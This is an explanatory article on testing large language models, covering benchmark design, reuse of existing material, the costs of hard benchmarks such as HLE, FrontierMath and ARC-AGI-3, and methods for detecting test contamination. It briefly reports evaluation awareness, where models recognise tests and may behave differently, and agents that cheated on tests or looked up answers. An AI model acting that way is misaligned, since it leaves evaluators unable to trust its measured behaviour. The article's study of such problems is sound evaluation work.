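# Evaluating large language models without building a new benchmark each time

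## What a test of a language model needs, and what can be reused

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers, researchers and governments test these models to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. They usually compare models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A hard benchmark is expensive to write, the best models often become too good for it within months, and its questions can end up in the training text of later models. Researchers have therefore looked for existing material to use instead: old tests, completed work, survey answers, newly published results, and users' conversations with earlier chatbots. Most of this material needs some preparation, and how much depends on which parts of a test it already contains.

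### How developers make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers inside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training produces the weights in two main stages.

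In pre-training, developers run a huge body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are inaccurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine it by training it further on smaller, chosen datasets and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is right.

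A model's training cutoff is the date after which the developer intends to add nothing to its training data. But developers sometimes continue training a model after its release, and many products let the model search the web or a database of recent facts. A tester who wants to know what a model can work out about last month's events has to switch off the search tools.

### Inputs, answer key and scoring rule

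Any test of a language model has three parts. The inputs are whatever the model receives, such as a question, a set of files, or the first half of a conversation. The answer key is the reference for judging the response. The scoring rule turns that judgement into a number. Each question or task in a test is called an item.

Multiple-choice questions show the input, answer key and scoring rule in their simplest form. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 such questions in 57 subjects. In one high-school mathematics question, the model must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The input is a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples in one version of the test, and then the question with its options. The answer key is the letter B, because the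 list includes both ends and 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. To score the model, testers take whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as its answer, and report the share of questions on which that answer matches the key. Blind guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In one of the easiest, the model has to write a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The input is the function's name and a description with two examples. For code, the answer key consists of unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which call the function on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. This works better than comparing the program's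 text with a reference program, because there are many ways to write a correct program and a wrong one may differ from the reference by a single character. The scoring rule is to run the model's program in an isolated environment and count the problem as solved if the program passes the tests.

There is a further choice hidden in that rule. A model can write a different program each time, so the testers must decide how many attempts it gets. Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they generated a larger number *n* of programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

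$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. If two programs out of five pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The model, the problem and the answer key are the same in both cases, and only the scoring rule has changed. Two published scores on one benchmark are comparable only if the testers also agreed on details of this sort.

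Many useful tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no correct multiple-choice answer or set of unit tests. For these, testers often use a grader, which is a program or a second language model that labels or scores the output according to written instructions. Graders allow testers to evaluate more kinds of tasks, but any mistakes they make become errors in the score.

### Saturation, contamination and human baselines

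A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the differences between the top models lie within statistical noise and that their scores approach the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster at a low score, only the first condition holds. The paper calls this stagnation, and a new type of model may end it.

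A test is contaminated when its items, their answers or close equivalents appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, because their models had trained on much of GitHub, which already hosted solutions to many existing programming exercises.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The conditions should also be the same, so *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The choice of people can matter even more. On MMLU, crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the results of strong exam candidates where they had them and educated guesses where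 they didn't. "Human level" on that test could mean either number. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach the human baseline, since it may still measure differences between models above that level.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some tests measure a model's capability (what it can do), while others measure its propensity (how it tends to behave). Propensity includes whether a model flatters users, takes risks, or answers when it lacks the information to do so. A model that is very good at assigning staff to tasks may still favour one sex, and a test of its planning skill alone could miss this bias.

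Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. More capability always helps, or at least never hurts. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on an item is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *θ* is the capability of the model under test, *b* the difficulty of the item, and *a* a number for how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The curve rises from 0 towards 1 and passes one half where capability equals difficulty. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit *b*<sub>u</sub> and multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

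$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The result is a hill-shaped curve. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle bet is best. A very cautious model takes the sure $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve flattens out at 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

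This treatment needs items with a best answer. Many propensities have no such items, and the natural measurement is a rate, such as how many replies in 100,000 contain an invented source. A rate depends heavily on the mix of inputs. To learn how often users will meet a fault, testers need inputs that resemble ordinary use, in roughly the same proportions, while a test of capability can consist entirely of rare and difficult problems.

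Tests of capabilities and tests of propensities also fail differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that solves a hard problem absent from its training data evidently has the capability to do so, but a failure may be due to a confusing instruction or a missing tool. When testing propensities, the bigger danger is evaluation awareness, which means the model recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

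### Five kinds of reuse

The table shows what each kind of existing material supplies. "Ready-made" is a loose term here, because someone still has to select and clean the records.

| Material | Ready-made | Still to make | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests | Inputs, answer key, scoring rule, often past scores | Statistical analysis, choice of items, runs of new models | Capability |
| Existing human work | Task, files, finished work, sometimes checks on it | Filtering, a working environment, often a scoring rule | Capability |
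| Recorded answers | Questions and what people answered | Common format, response distributions, prompts, scoring rule | Either |
| Later results | Answer key | Questions that do not give the result away, date checks, scoring rule | Capability |
| User conversations | Inputs, sometimes graders for known faults | Removal of personal data, new replies, search for new faults | Propensity |

Reusing an existing test saves the most writing, because all three parts already exist. The new work is statistical. In its report AI 800-3, for example, the US standards agency NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three existing benchmarks to estimate each score's uncertainty more precisely.

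Reusing existing human work saves the effort of inventing tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew its tasks from GitHub, where a user reports a fault or requests a feature in an "issue" and a developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. The input was the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and the answer key was the project's own tests, including those that came with the developer's change. The team still had to filter about 90,000 pull requests down to 2,294. They discarded those that resolved no issue or changed no tests, those that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing once the developer's fix was in place.

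Recorded answers are a form of human-behaviour data, which are records of what people answered, chose, wrote or did, collected for a purpose other than testing the model. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) drew on 20 datasets from surveys and experiments. The answer key for each item is a response distribution, the share of a group that gave each possible answer, so a model does well if it predicts that, say, 70% chose one option and 30% the other. Although the questions and answers already existed, the team still had to put every question into multiple-choice form, add up individual answers into distributions, describe each group in a prompt and devise a score. Predicting other people's answers is a capability. The same records can measure a propensity if testers instead put the question to the model itself and compare its choice with people's.

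An experimental result that first appears after a model's training cutoff can serve as a test answer, because it cannot have been in the training data. A person or a program must still write the question and check that the result was not circulating in a draft or a talk before the cutoff. The advantage is temporary, because the next model will have a later cutoff.

User conversations have no answer key. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's reply from a recorded conversation, leaving a conversation prefix that ends with the user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and graders label it for faults instead of comparing it with a correct answer. OpenAI had to set up the software for replaying conversations only once, and it could reuse its existing graders for known faults. Finding faults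 that no one has yet described takes a separate search.

Several of these projects, including SWE-bench and SimBench, are benchmarks under the definition used here, but their makers assembled them once from existing records instead of commissioning new questions. Earlier benchmarks also reused existing material. Students collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, and *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses college entrance exams, law school admission tests and mathematics competitions. Once published, such a set can saturate and leak like any other, but the procedure for collecting it may stay useful longer. Jimenez and colleagues point out that SWE-bench's procedure takes little human effort to repeat, so testers can gather issues that are newer than the model they want to test.

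## What it costs to build and run a hard benchmark

Repeating the SWE-bench procedure is cheap because software developers have already done the expensive work of finding the faults, fixing them and writing the tests. A team that writes a hard benchmark from scratch has to pay experts to write the items and more experts to check them. It may also need people to sit the test for a human baseline, and a software environment for the model to act in. This takes months, and the models improve in the meantime. There is then a computing cost for each model tested.

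### Authors and reviewers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. To collect them, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed.

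Question writers had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then read each question one to three times and helped its writer improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers chose the final set. For every question in the public benchmark, writers logged about 28 attempts and human reviewers read about five questions.

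The prize pool of $200 per public question understates the cost. With only 550 prizes, at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won no money. The first round also involved at least 13,000 reviews, which would be another $325,000 of work at an assumed half-hour each and $50 an hour. The team got much of this labour in exchange for academic credit, which may be harder to arrange for later exams of this kind.

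GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, needed fewer people but a lot of checking. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, said on its podcast that many experts reviewed each question. They also tried questions from outside their own field, which showed, for instance, that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The first complete version had 350 problems, 50 of them in an especially difficult group called Tier 4. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

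A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, used Epoch AI's job adverts to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. The adverts offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and $2,000 a month for full-time contributors, plus about $100,000 in total for a project lead. For 350 problems, the same rates give roughly $200,000 to $930,000 before overheads, depending mostly on how many contributors were paid monthly. Even the top figure may be too low for Tier 4. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, each Tier 4 problem took a professor or postdoc several weeks of research. At three weeks each, 50 problems would take about three person-years.

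Hard benchmarks still need work after publication. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The HLE team partly replicated the finding and later launched a version that it revises regularly.

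### Human baselines and software environments

ARC-AGI-3 needs a lot of software and many human testers, but no expert authors. It is a set of 135 small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation built it. The foundation set up its own game studio and wrote a new engine after finding the commercial engine Unity too slow to work with. Developers usually had three or four games in progress at once, and coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. Automated players then played up to a million random moves per game to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

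The human baseline is part of the scoring rule. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so a model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Ten members of the public therefore tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed. If everyone came once and attempted nine games, the payments came to between $57,500 and $80,000, not counting staff or the testing centre in San Francisco. This cost was modest because the testers needed no qualifications. If a mathematician charged $100 an hour and averaged five hours per problem, attempting all 350 FrontierMath problems once would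 cost $175,000.

### How long hard benchmarks last

Burnham dates the saturation of GPQA to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release. He credits the effort that went into the test for its lasting past the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering and quickly saturated some mathematics benchmarks.

HLE has also lasted longer than Phan and colleagues thought it might. When they released it in January 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, partly because they had filtered out questions that models could answer. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but the best score on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of 1 May 2026 was still 46.4%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. The two scores aren't directly comparable,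 and errors in the full set's answer key may have lowered the earlier one.

The same problem makes FrontierMath's lifespan hard to measure, because a benchmark with many wrong answers can look unsaturated even after the best models have solved most of its valid items. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the corrected version showed a significant increase in mathematical ability, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Epoch AI has since moved to harder problems. Its *AI in math* page lists FrontierMath Erdős, announced on 1 September 2026, a set of 68 problems that no one had solved as of August. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the benchmark run.

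ARC-AGI-3 had the shortest useful life. When ARC Prize announced it on 25 March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The benchmark still separates Astra from weaker models, but it can barely measure any improvement over Astra. ARC Prize had published lessons from a preview in August 2025, so the last stage of development alone took seven months, longer than the five and a half months it took a model to nearly max out the finished test. An expensive benchmark evidently isn't guaranteed to last. ARC-AGI-1, a much simpler set of static puzzles, lasted from 2019 to 2024.

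### What one run costs

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites three figures to show how expensive testing has become. One pass of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000, testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, and the cost of benchmarking leading models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. All three figures have real sources, but each applies more narrowly than it seems to.

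Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other runs together.

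Costs vary widely between benchmarks. An evaluation averaged $13 on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Cost also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. By the time of *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard had grown to 242 runs costing about $46,000, or an average of $190 each. The most expensive run on GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, cost $2,829 before any discount for repeated text.

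Running a benchmark takes people's time as well as computing. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the job. They also had to throw out an expensive set of completed runs because the scaffold's worked examples included real test items.

The $26,000 ARC-AGI-3 run is one of 12 that ARC Prize published for Astra, covering six levels of reasoning effort in two software set-ups. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, the run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. The other set-up preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, and the run that scored 99.9% there cost $18,817. The 12 runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and about $358,500 in total. The most expensive run in each set-up was the one with reasoning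 turned off. The $26,098 run covered 55 games, so it cost about $475 per game, compared with a fee of about $13 for each game a human tester attempted. ARC Prize already limits the cost by stopping a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by token prices at the time. They covered three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), a mock mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench). Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, so the trend is based on very few data points.

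Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Record-setting runs can still become more expensive. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the run costs ten times more. The estimated 3- to 18-fold growth therefore applies to testers who want to evaluate the best model as soon as it appears. Those who can wait, or who only need to know whether a cheap model has reached last year's level, face falling prices. How much the growth matters also depends on the starting price. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the median cost of running GPQA-Diamond was eight cents. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, though the average cost has stayed roughly flat.

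Some benchmarks are cheap to run. GardenBench has about 100 everyday tasks with exact answers, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run the whole set every day for less than $50. But its tasks are short, and most of the expensive benchmarks require long sequences of actions.

### Putting the costs together

If a benchmark costs *C* to build and stays useful for *L* months, and testers run *n* models a month at a cost of *r* each, its monthly cost is

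$$\frac{C}{L} + nr$$

In this illustration, *C* is $500,000, the size of the HLE prize pool, and testers run four models a month. The table uses two lifespans and two run costs: the $190 average from the agent leaderboard and the $26,000 from ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't describe any one benchmark.

| Cost per run | Useful for 24 months | Useful for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | $21,600 a month | $84,100 a month |
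| $26,000 | $124,800 a month | $187,300 a month |

When runs are cheap, almost the whole cost is construction, so how long the benchmark lasts matters most. When runs are expensive, the computing bill overtakes the construction cost after about 20 models. Reusing existing tasks can remove much of the construction cost, *C*, but each model still has to attempt them, so the cost per run, *r*, stays the same. Shortening a test lowers *r* but not *C*.

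### The case for building anyway

Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks at Epoch AI, think people have become too pessimistic about building and running hard benchmarks. Adamczewski accepts that harder benchmarks cost more, but says their results are also worth more, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. If only one benchmark remained unsaturated, it would be very valuable to the team that had it. Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue.

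Hard benchmarks cost very little compared with AI development. Burnham mentions companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on developing AI, and $2 million, the top of the forum estimate for FrontierMath, is 0.02% of $10 billion. Society can clearly afford hard benchmarks, and their value may well keep pace with their cost, but it's less clear that independent testers can afford them. FrontierMath shows what may happen when they can't. OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians were unaware of the details. Gundlach and colleagues add that the rising cost of running benchmarks burdens small academic groups.

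AI can also speed up construction. Adamczewski guessed that it doubles his speed on technical work, though he noted that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham says the bottleneck for FrontierMath's newer set of unsolved problems is coming up with the idea, where models don't help much. The ARC-AGI-3 team had the same bottleneck. If AI doubles the speed of half the work, the total time falls by only a quarter.

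Even halving *C* would save only 8% in the table's case of expensive runs and a 24-month life. The time saved could matter more than the money. If the foundation had finished the last seven months of work on ARC-AGI-3 in half the time, the test would have been useful for about nine months instead of five and a half. The evidence that AI can help is strongest for checking problems, since the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath led to corrections in problems that expert mathematicians had already vetted.

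To reduce the risk of wasted work, Burnham recommends first publishing a few items from the harder end of the planned range and stopping if models solve them. At FrontierMath's advertised rates, a trial of ten problems would cost $3,000 to $10,000, which is good value. A trial works less well when the first item needs months of software development, as Burnham acknowledges. It also measures only the models that exist at the time. Adamczewski ran into this problem with MirrorCode, a programming benchmark on which models had solved many of the early tasks before its release. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, would have passed any such trial easily, because the best models still scored below 1% on release day.

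Burnham claims that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 supports him because it refuted a specific prediction, although it came some months after the benchmark's release. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved the games, but Astra, in its better set-up, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

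But discovering that a test is saturated takes far fewer items than ranking models on it. If a model solves 20 out of 20 items drawn at random from a planned benchmark, its true success rate is above 86% with 95% confidence, because a model with a lower rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. Testing it on the full set of hundreds or thousands of items would add little evidence of saturation. So the argument is a good reason to publish a disappointing trial, but a much weaker reason to spend $500,000 finishing the benchmark.

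## How test questions leak into training data, and what can be done

Contamination can ruin a benchmark long before models are good enough to saturate it. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because many developers keep their training data secret. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues looked at 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% came with no analysis of contamination (*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, 2026).

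### How leaks happen

The simplest leak occurs when programs that collect web pages for pre-training copy a benchmark's questions and answers, which its makers usually post online so that others can run the test. Developers can try to delete these files, but other steps in cleaning the data may make any that remain more common. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *GAPERON* that the quality filters developers use to separate well-written, informative pages from junk tend to give leaked test questions very high ratings. If a developer keeps only the best-rated tenth of a collection, and nearly all the leaked questions are in that tenth, they become almost ten times as common in the text that remains.

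Answers can also spread without the benchmark file. People discuss exam questions on forums, teachers reuse them in lecture notes, and the solution to a programming task may be part of a project's public history. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. The task's hidden unit tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework that the task concerns. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, so deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't have prevented it.

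Leaked test questions are harder to find when they have been reworded or translated, but they can still raise a model's score. *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a small model (13 billion weights) performed about as well as GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions, which a search for matching text would have missed. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite research reporting that leaks can also cross from one language to another. In their own survey of 242 multilingual datasets, 56% of the language versions were translations from English, so one leaked English test can affect its versions in many other languages.

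Developers can also train on test questions deliberately, as Godey and colleagues did openly to measure the effect. Their models had scored below others of similar size. Further training on a mixture that included benchmark test sets made their scores competitive, but moderately reduced the quality of their writing. Even when test questions made up 75% of the mixture, the models beat comparable open ones by only a modest margin. They also reached competitive scores on benchmarks that the team had left out of the mixture, so training on exam-style questions may by itself raise scores. But that evidence is mixed, because another version of the models barely improved after training on the training questions that some benchmarks supply.

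Finally, an agent with web access can look up answers during the test. This isn't strictly contamination, since nothing has entered the training data, and inspecting the model won't reveal it. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite reports from NIST and Anthropic of agents that recognised or cheated on a test. Testers have to block the relevant sites or read the agent's logs. Using questions written after the training cutoff doesn't help if the answers are online by the day of the test.

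### Searching for the question

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for the question. The tester splits the question into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and counts how many appear in the training text. This requires access to the training data, and it misses reworded or translated copies.

Testers can't search a closed model's training data, but they can search the web for the test questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer appeared there too. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions had leaked onto the web. A search engine's index isn't a training set, so this result doesn't show whether any of them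 were in a particular model's training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar also give an "estimated performance gain" of about 4 percentage points from contamination. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). A model with the same accuracy would get the same estimate even if it had never seen any of the pages.

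### Hiding part of the question

Another method needs no access to the training data. The tester hides part of an item and asks the model to reproduce the missing text exactly. A model that has never seen the item should have trouble doing this, especially if the missing part is a wrong answer option, which the model can't work out from the question.

Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on the same 513 questions with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. In one version, they replaced a wrong option with a mask, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. In the other, they removed the longest suitable word from the question. They flagged an item if the model recovered at least half of the option's tokens or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the items.

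That figure is much too high as an estimate of how many questions leaked. The models recovered 47.4% of the missing words, but many words are easy to guess from the rest of a sentence. Options can be predictable too, as in the MMLU counting question described earlier, where someone who sees 75, 76 and 23 could easily guess that the fourth option is 22. The stricter result, that models reproduced 14.2% of the wrong options exactly, is better evidence of a leak, though it still includes some lucky guesses.

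DeepSeek-R1's results also look faulty. It reproduced no word or option exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. It also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than chance. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive kind of memorisation, but more likely their software misread the reasoning model's long answers.

A masked-item test can also miss leaks. A model may have learned the answer to a question without being able to recite the wording, and post-training may have taught it not to recite documents.

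### Comparing the item with other versions of itself

A more sensitive approach uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Training on a text lowers its perplexity. But short, simple sentences have low perplexity anyway, so the tester needs something to compare it with.

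Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, solve this problem before publishing the test. A language model rewrites each item several times, with a different hidden watermark in each version. The watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a secret key determines. The makers publish one version and keep the others. Later, for each item *i*, they subtract the average perplexity of the *m* private versions from that of the public one:

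$$d_i = \mathrm{PPL}(\text{public}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{PPL}(\text{private}_{ij})$$

If the model has never seen the test, these differences should average about zero, because chance alone decided which version became public. If it trained on the public version, the average should be negative. A *t*-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, shows whether chance could plausibly explain the result.

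To test STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B, a small open model, on 6.7 billion tokens of text. They included four benchmarks, each appearing only once and making up less than 0.001% of the total. STAMP detected all four. The *p*-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the model hadn't trained on the test, ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0000066. STAMP gave no false positives on models that hadn't trained on the items, and about 600 items were enough for a clear result.

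STAMP has two serious limits. Testers need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They also need to have prepared the private versions before publishing the benchmark, so the method can't check one that is already online.

Some testers try to get around the second limit by comparing the original questions with machine-written rewordings. Rastogi and colleagues warn against this, because language models tend to prefer machine-written text whether or not they have seen the original. A simple classifier using only word counts could usually tell the human and machine versions apart on four of the five datasets they checked.

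Another comparison uses the order of the questions. A model trained on the published file should give a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. This comparison doesn't require rewording the questions, but it assumes that large parts of the file were processed together during training, so it misses questions that reached the training data one at a time.

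### Writing a twin of the test

None of these methods measures how much a leak raised the score. Testers can measure that by writing a new test of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. The best-known example is GSM1k, which a team at the data company Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Those models are now obsolete, but this method is still the most direct way to measure the effect of a leak. Its drawbacks are that people have to write a new test, and that any difference in difficulty between the two tests looks like contamination.

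Zhao and colleagues automated the procedure for five language datasets, covering tasks such as recognising the emotion in a tweet. A language model picks out the people, places and organisations in an item, and a news database supplies recent facts about them. The model then rewrites the item with these facts in a way meant to keep the original label. A further step checks the label and sends faulty items back. Scores fell by 5.42% for three commercial models and by 3.62% for eight open ones.

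Zhao and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may be more contaminated. But their human reviewers judged only 94% to 97% of the sampled rewritten items to be accurate, depending on the dataset. Errors of 3% to 6% in the new answer key could lower scores by about the same amount. The paper offers a second explanation for the substantial drops on the emotion and stance tasks, which is that new facts can change how people express feelings and opinions.

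Reddy M and Karmakar ran a simpler version on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question to describe its main subjects indirectly instead of naming them, and the six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But an indirect description adds a step to the problem, so some of the fall would occur without any leak. The effect also varied widely by model, with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each losing 14.6 points and GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, gaining 0.6. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points instead of 7.0, so the size of the overall drop is uncertain.

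Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that leaks typically add a few percentage points to a model's score. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this may not change the ranking of models if all of them benefit equally. But a few points can be as large as the progress that a nearly saturated benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

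OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. In the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI said it stopped because many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and because models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

To check the tests, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a specific function name, and others checked for additional features it didn't mention. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so by early 2026 there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

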